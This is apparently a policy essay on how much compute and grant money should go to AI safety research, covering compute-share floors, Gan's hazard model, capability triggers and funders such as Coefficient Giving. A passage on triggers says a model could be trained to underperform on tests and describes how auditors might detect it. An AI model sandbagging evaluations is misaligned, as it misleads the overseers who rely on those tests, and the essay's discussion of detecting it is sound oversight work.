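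In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research, which would let the safety share vary. In their illustration, a company cuts the capability share from 64% to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the share for research with little effect on capability grows from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

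The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk to a required share of compute. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a ceiling of, for example, 1% a month. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42%. A company could comply by slowing down, doing more safety work or choosing a safer but less efficient design. However, companies would put pressure on the assessors, and bias in a risk estimate is hard to prove. The group also concedes that a limit on near-term risk may do little to support safety research that takes years to produce results.

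The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests an "if-then" rule without setting a share of compute for safety. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, making models safer or helping society withstand their effects. The rule commits nobody to slowing down if the danger never appears. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who helped write the institute's report, say they aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the downsides.

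### How Gan's model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months. The model starts at the Automated Coder milestone and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, getting from start to end takes 18 months.

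The company moves through this period at a pace of

pace = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

As models improve, they make research ten times as productive. Progress is proportional to the square root of the research share, so halving that share slows progress by 29%.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. If safety's share of compute is s, the stock grows each month by

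0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

The first half stands for learning that needs no compute of its own, such as studying models already in use. Knowledge then lowers the hazard, the monthly chance that humans permanently lose control of AI if they haven't already:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up for as long as models of a given capability exist. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. If 5% of compute goes to safety, eight months of research halves the hazard from then on. At 15%, halving it takes about six months.

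If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

A regulator tries to make this probability as small as possible under two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. Customers may also lose no more than a set part of the value of their services, 11.5% in the main case. That value is proportional to the square root of the compute they get, so the first cuts reduce it least. If capability research keeps its 50%, the customers' share can fall from 45% to 35.2%, since √(35.2/45) is about 0.885. This raises the safety share by 9.8 points, to 14.8%.

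### A constant share or an early surge

A schedule that spends more on safety early costs customers the same overall and lowers the risk further.

| Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger than knowledge gained late, because nearly all of the danger is still ahead. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

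The "early" period lasts for most of the 18 months, because progress speeds up so much that the company reaches the halfway point in capability only in about month 15. The schedule in the last row keeps the safety share above 5% until then. The schedule in the row above cuts it to 5% after about 12 months, which takes away four-fifths of the safety team's chips at once. Three-quarters of the danger at full speed arises in the second half of the capability range, so the cut comes before most of it. A company with real doubts about its safety methods would be reckless to make that cut.

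Gan assumes the model's hazards rather than estimating them. The 75% figure and a 40% figure for a well-regulated transition both come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example". Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. If the full-speed risk were 25%, the constant share would lower it to 16.3% and the early surge to 13.8%. The comparison between schedules is therefore more informative than any of the percentages.

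### Who gives up the compute

The extra compute for safety can also come from capability research. Each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by about three days. Moving that point cuts 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new stage.

But that delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need at the end. Taking compute from customers reduces hazard by 0.084 for each unit of service lost. Taking it from capability research reduces hazard by less (0.062) if customers could use all those chips immediately, and by more (0.111) if they could use none of them.

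In the main case, capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety regardless once it uses more than 64% of compute. Gan cites Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator, which implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan still takes it as a sign that Anthropic should find more compute for safety by slowing capability research. A safety floor alone wouldn't make Anthropic do so, because a company could meet the floor entirely by taking compute from its customers.

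### Choosing a share before knowing what works

Gan also tests what a regulator loses by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. The test covers 13 possibilities. For example, safety research may be only a quarter as productive as assumed, its results may lose half their value on stronger models, or the danger may continue after the period ends. Safety research may also have a capability spillover, making AI systems more capable as well as safer.

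Gan finds the best constant shares for each possibility, assuming the regulator knows which one is true. A regulator who doesn't know has to choose one set of constant shares for all of them. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is with those shares than with the informed regulator's, and the uninformed regulator picks the shares that keep the largest regret as small as possible.

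In the ten possibilities without spillover, regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points. How well safety research works doesn't affect what it costs customers, and it hardly changes which affordable shares are best, so the regulator can choose almost the same shares without knowing how well the research works as it would if it knew.

For the case with spillover, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The largest regret is then between 4.9 and 8.4 points, depending on the limit on lost services and on how many of the freed chips customers can use. Spillover gives customers better models sooner, so they lose less when compute goes to safety research, and an informed regulator would choose more of it. In one case, a fixed safety share of 14.5% leaves a risk of 58.7%, while the best constant shares would have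 left 53.2%. Almost all the regret comes from doing too little safety research, and the faster progress itself adds only 0.6 points of risk.

Both regulators in the test have to keep their shares constant, so the 0.28 is not proof that fixing a share adds almost no risk. Even when the regulator knows how safety research works, the best constant share leaves the risk 6.7 points higher than the early surge does. The main reason to have an adjustable limit is that a regulator can learn something halfway through and change course, and no regulator in the test does this. Regret can also be small when the risk is enormous. If danger stays at full strength after the period ends, the chosen shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, and the best constant shares do no better.

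### Why some would spend later

Under ptd's rule, the safety share reaches 25% at 205 points and keeps rising. ptd cites an estimate that Gan's period would end at about 210 points, so ptd's share would still be rising long after Gan's had fallen to the minimum. The AI Futures Project's floor is closer to Gan's schedule because it could apply from the start of the period, but it wouldn't fall afterwards. The group also wants most of any slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous.

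Suppose a company will run 1 unit of risk in the first quarter of a year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 7 in the fourth. A safety project that cuts all later risk by 10% removes 1.4 units if the company finishes it before the year begins, but only 0.7 if it finishes just before the last quarter. Waiting is better only if the late project would cut risk by more than 20%.

The AI Futures Project expects something like this, because more capable AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. In Gan's main case, better models make capability research ten times as productive and safety research no more productive at all. That is a strange combination, and it favours spending early. Gan does work out what it would take to reverse the result. As long as neither share has hit a limit, the ratio of the safety share to the customers' share changes at this rate:

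2 × growth in safety productivity − 2 × (hazard now ÷ hazard still ahead) − growth in compute + 2 × discount rate − growth in model quality

The growth in compute, less discounting, is enough to make the ratio fall by at least 10% a month. The ratio could rise only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the whole period, and it might not rise even then. Gan's result can therefore hold if safety research improves moderately, but perhaps not if automation improves it as much as its most optimistic supporters expect.

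The model also assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. Compute grows eightfold during the 18 months, so a third of it at the end is eight times as many chips as a third at the start, but in the model the company learns the same amount from each. If learning also grew with the square root of total compute, the growth in compute would drop out of the formula, and the case for spending early would depend on the remaining terms.

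Knowledge may also go out of date, because a method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones. Some research would then have to wait until those models exist. The ratio can rise in only one of Gan's 13 possibilities, which combines this loss of knowledge with growing productivity.

Gan treats safety compute as research that builds lasting knowledge, but the AI Futures Project points out that safety work can also need compute while a model is running, for example to monitor it. A company can't do this monitoring in advance, and it will probably need more compute for it as it runs more and stronger models, even if the best time for research has passed. A single share for "safety" doesn't distinguish between these uses, and a company could reasonably put most of its research compute in early and most of its monitoring compute in later.

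In some models of economic growth, the best safety share also rises over time, because people value survival more relative to extra consumption as they get richer. Gan gives each unit of service the same weight at every date, so that reason to wait does not apply.

There is less conflict over what to do now. Gan's period begins at Automated Coder, so the model doesn't cover what share a company should set aside before then. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a floor of 5% to 20% soon, partly to settle the publication rules. This would also prepare a company to use a much larger share when Gan's period begins. It seems safer to raise the share before Automated Coder and keep it high until the company has good evidence that its methods work than to wait for 205 points or cut back on a schedule.

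### What could raise the share

A rule that raises the share with capability needs a measure of capability. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single published score calculated by an outside organisation. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 31 points below ptd's threshold. If the record rose by 14 points a year, it would reach the threshold in early 2029, or by the end of 2027 at twice that rate. A company that waited for the threshold would have little time to hire people who could use a quarter of its chips, and progress might be much faster by then.

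A single threshold also makes the required share jump suddenly. A company that uses 6% of its compute for safety would not have to add anything at 204 points but would have to add 19 percentage points at 205, so it would have good reason to dispute the score. A gradual rule could start at 5% at 175 points and add two percentage points for every three points on the index, reaching 15% at 190 and 25% at 205. A three-point error in the score would then change the required share by only two percentage points. Companies would also start building up safety research much earlier.

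Like any trigger, the index could miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. General ability may be a poor guide to whether a model can do harm or would try to. A company's strongest model may be one it uses only internally, so the AI Futures Project wants auditors to test internal models too. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the same tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by searching the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also suggests keeping some tests private.

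According to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI showed in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, suggested using this measure to manage the pace of AI, and asked other companies to publish the same figures. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity is e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(p) and p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations.

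Unlike a test score, perplexity can be tracked while a model is still training, so a limit based on it could take effect before the model is finished. But the number depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so companies would have to use the same hidden text and a common unit, such as loss per character. Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, when a company could make a model far better at programming without improving its perplexity at all. It would therefore work better as an early warning alongside other tests than as the only trigger.

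The Automated Coder milestone would be even harder to use as a trigger. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI, and nobody can observe that preference directly. The group warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

### What counts as safety research

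Any share for safety depends on what companies may count towards it, and many projects make a model both safer and more capable.

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capability work. Limiting that work should slow AI progress substantially, companies shouldn't be able to escape the limit by redescribing what they do, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three, but they reject that definition because it would leave no room for safety research or customer access, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would ignore activities that use very little compute, which spares auditors many small disputes.

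Larsen and Dean would have companies log every job that runs on their chips. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs, and any work that improved capability at all would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety. In the version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a public report about every two weeks. The report would describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those the company had labelled as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would check the report.

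Counting mixed work as capability research makes sense for a cap on capability research, but it could do harm if regulators applied the same rule to a safety floor. Suppose a company spends 6% of its compute on pure safety research and 4% on work that advances both safety and capabilities. Only the 6% would count towards the floor, while the 4% would count towards the cap. The company would have a reason to drop the mixed work, which may include some of its most useful safety research.

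The AI Futures Project would avoid most of the need to sort safety research from capability research by requiring companies to publish the results. A company could still use its safety compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. However, companies may keep their best models and code out of research that they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The group would therefore let them withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, as long as auditors made sure that any capability advances were published.

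It also considers having auditors estimate how much capability each company gains from its safety research, and adjusting the floor to match. Gan's results suggest that this information would be valuable. In one version of the test, knowing whether there is such spillover cuts the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive doesn't reduce it.

How a regulator should respond to spillover depends on what else it limits. The AI Futures Project and Gan both assume that compute used for safety advances capability a fifth as much as the same compute used for capability research. In Gan's model, where capability research gets half of all compute, raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up progress by only about 2%. Under the AI Futures Project's floors, capability research gets 5% of compute, and spillover from the 25% for safety adds the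 equivalent of another 5%. By Gan's square-root formula, progress would be about 41% faster than without the spillover. A regulator that mainly wants to slow AI down would have good reason to respond to the discovery of spillover by lowering the safety floor or tightening the publication rules, while Gan's regulator would respond by increasing safety research.

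## Grant budgets for AI safety research

Researchers outside the AI companies have no claim on those companies' chips. Most work in universities and nonprofits and depend on grants. Their funders must set a total budget without knowing how large the risk from AI is, how far money can reduce it, or how much the field can use well in a year (its absorptive capacity).

### What a country should be willing to pay

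In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of national income. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of national income in lost activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3%.

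The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones's model weighs lower consumption today against a better chance of survival, and allows for spending that only partly works. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of national income a year was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

In its main case, Klement on Investing's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* supports spending about four times as much on AI safety as the US government spends on defence. If the risk is half as large, the best amount is 8.3% of national income a year. If spending can cut the risk by only a fifth instead of a half, it is 5.9%. Counting future generations raises the best amount to 29.5%.

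More effective spending can either raise or lower the best budget, so people who think safety research is easy and people who think it is hopeless can both favour a small one. Suppose spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and every $7,000 per person halves the remaining removable risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, another dollar per person is worth spending as long as it lowers each person's risk by at least one in ten million. The best budget is then about $16,000 per person. If each halving cost only $700, the best budget would fall to about $3,900 per person, because little removable risk would be left after that. If each halving cost $35,000, the best budget would be zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

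Nobody knows what halving the risk would cost, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. But the case for spending much more doesn't depend on his model alone. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use supports much more spending on catastrophic risks in general.

One per cent of US national income is about $300 billion a year, hundreds of times what any funder gives to AI safety research. Grantmakers couldn't spend that much well next year, but the country could also give up income for safety by developing AI more slowly. Much of what it gave up in response to COVID-19 was likewise income from lost business.

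### How fast to spend a fortune

A donor can fund research now or invest the money and fund more research later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates the best spending schedule for funders who want a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all human mental work. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In most cases the best schedule was only 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest.

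*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many experts have since come to expect powerful AI sooner. A reader commented that in all the paper's results, the heaviest spending began after the most likely date for AGI. That could make sense if the field is growing fast enough to use money much better later, but the reader found it strange enough to count against the model.

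In a much simpler model, shorter timelines favor faster spending. Suppose each year's progress is proportional to the square root of that year's spending, unspent money earns 5% after inflation, and AGI has the same chance p of arriving every year. Suppose also that research is useless once AGI arrives. The donor then maximizes expected progress by spending 2p − 5% of the remaining capital each year. If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress, the best share is p.

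| Yearly chance of AGI | Average wait | Best share, square-root returns | Best share, faster-diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 years | 15% | 10% |
| 25% | 4 years | 45% | 25% |

Shorter timelines raise the best spending rate in both columns, but by much less if the field struggles to use a lot of money at once. Two donors who agree that AGI is four years away can therefore disagree about whether to spend a quarter of their money this year or nearly half. In another timing model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, though its author doesn't think the model is correct.

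### Coefficient Giving has a bar and no ceiling

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main grantmaker for the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

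Coefficient Giving states no ceiling for this work. It plans to keep growing for as long as it finds projects worth backing, and expects to turn down many good ones to concentrate on the best. This quality bar works more like Weitzman's charge than like a cap, because total spending rises and falls with the supply of projects that clear it. Staff time is another limit, which the organisation describes as the main thing stopping it from having more impact.

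The $1 billion is a total of commitments, so grantees will spend it over several years. Epoch AI's renewal, for example, is $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation at about $21 billion combined, so the 2026 commitments are about 5% of that. That money also pays for work on global health, farm animals and biosecurity.

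Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers individual grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months, and $20 million to over $200 million to expand one. Founders can ask for the next stage as soon as the work is going well, even after three months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

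Tailwind offers more funding to projects that are succeeding. This resembles a soft budget constraint, but the harmful kind rescues projects that are failing. Tailwind's approach still depends on distinguishing successful projects from failing ones. Coefficient Giving warns founders that nonprofits can't use rising revenue to judge whether their work is useful, and that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure.

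Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more. It thinks some grantees plan too small, perhaps because they spent years with little money, whereas most funders in the earlier sections worried that recipients would exaggerate their needs. The encouragement may be right, but it makes a large request weaker evidence of a large need.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

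The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more wealth and a much shorter record of giving. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. It gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) pointed out, whereas OpenAI's pledge of compute had an end date. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Part of that was a first instalment of the $25 billion, but it also covered jobs and community programmes. Even if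 all of it counted towards the $25 billion, the foundation would need 25 years to meet the commitment at $1 billion a year.

The $25 billion isn't a budget for AI safety research either. Making AI models safer is one part of the resilience programme, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, put its first grants at over $130 million, with more to follow. Taylor's update contains no rule for renewing grants. The OpenAI Foundation did extend one of its smaller funds, which supports community groups. It committed another $50 million for 2026 on top of the original $50 million, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

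### The Alignment Project's rounds

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a much smaller and more conventional fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities (AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025)). In February 2026 the institute added £12 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced its first 60 grants. The fund can give no more than its total of £27 million, but the institute can raise this limit by finding new partners.

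Grants are usually at most £1 million and average about £450,000. The fund awards them in rounds, and Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the fund expected a second round later that year. A researcher whose project succeeds early may therefore have to wait for the next round, while a Tailwind founder can apply at once.

### Why more money wouldn't reach China

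Independent AI safety groups in China have almost no money, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, although the country has 539 billionaires. China's 2016 Charity Law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support approved causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80% to 90% of their money from abroad, but within a few years they were getting about that share from domestic sources.

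State-backed institutes do much of China's safety research, but ChinaTalk notes that safety competes there with other work, including building more capable models. A graduate with an unfashionable idea has few places to pursue it. Raising a Western funder's budget would do little to change this, because the limit is on who may give or receive funding.

### Committing early or waiting for good projects

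Some funders want to commit large sums now because organisations take time to build. If a research group needs two years to reach full strength and AGI is four years away, money given today pays for two years of work at full strength, while the same money given in two years pays for none. Coefficient Giving makes this argument, and also wants the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. Gan's model of compute also favours early safety research.

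Some evidence suggests that organisations can grow quickly. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a large expansion at a safety research nonprofit after several funders made commitments in 2025. Both expansions are still plans, and it's too early to know whether the extra research will be as good.

The best evidence for waiting also comes from Coefficient Giving, which reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. Suppose the field employs 1,000 people at a total cost of $300,000 each, and can find and train only 200 more in a year. If its budget doubles from $300 million to $600 million, the new staff will use $60 million of the increase. The other $240 million has to go to higher pay, compute, or savings. Higher pay does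 some good if it draws researchers away from building more capable AI, but very little if safety groups only outbid each other.

Compute may loosen this constraint. The AI agents in Anthropic's demonstration cost about $22 an hour, so $50 million would pay for over two million hours of their work. People would still have to choose the problems and check the results, and people who can do that are in short supply. How much money the field can absorb may therefore depend largely on how well AI systems can do safety research without close supervision.

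It also isn't clear that funders should plan mainly for AGI arriving soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that some work, such as building a safety field in China, matters more if there is more time. But that work is slow, so postponing it also has drawbacks. Funders who doubt short timelines therefore have reason to support a wider range of projects, but only sometimes to hold money back.

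A funder can commit to a grant early and make part of the money conditional. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research group called Resolution, has a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much compute the group needs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution can recruit people knowing that more money is available, while Coefficient Giving holds back about a third of the grant in case good candidates don't appear. However, a group close to its hiring target has a reason to hire someone it would otherwise reject, so the funder should look at who joined as well as how many.

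This seems better than paying it all at once or making Resolution apply again later. A funder loses little if unspent money can go to another project, but a researcher who took a job elsewhere because the grant was uncertain is much harder to get back.

### What uncertain renewal costs

Small organisations suffer most from this uncertainty because they have few savings and often only one funder. Suppose a group of ten people depends on one-year grants and has an 80% chance of renewal each time. Its chance of getting three renewals in a row is only about 51%. If it learns the funder's decision only a month before the money runs out, all ten have good reason to look for other jobs in the meantime, even though the funder will probably renew.

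The group could protect itself by keeping six months of costs in the bank, but that leaves $1 million idle. If the funder promised six months of funding for closing down whenever it refused a renewal, it would pay that $1 million in one year out of five, or $200,000 a year on average. A funder with many grantees can also hold one reserve for all of them. Deciding on renewals six months earlier would protect the staff for even less money, though the funder would have seen less of the group's work.

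Large grants don't help the individuals and new projects that depend on smaller funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists one such funder, which gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, and warns that a transition may delay its payments. A delay of a few months would inconvenience an organisation with a three-year grant, but it may end the career of an independent researcher who needs the money for rent.

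Funders may also run short at the same time. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money depends on the value of the companies that safety researchers scrutinise. Anthropic has since listed its shares at a record $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and donors may well prefer other causes.

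If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, safety research might become less urgent as its funding shrank. But shares could also fall because interest rates rose or competition cut profits, while the models kept improving. Safety groups would then lose money even though their work was still urgent. Funders could guard against this by selling some shares early and holding the proceeds in assets that don't depend on AI.
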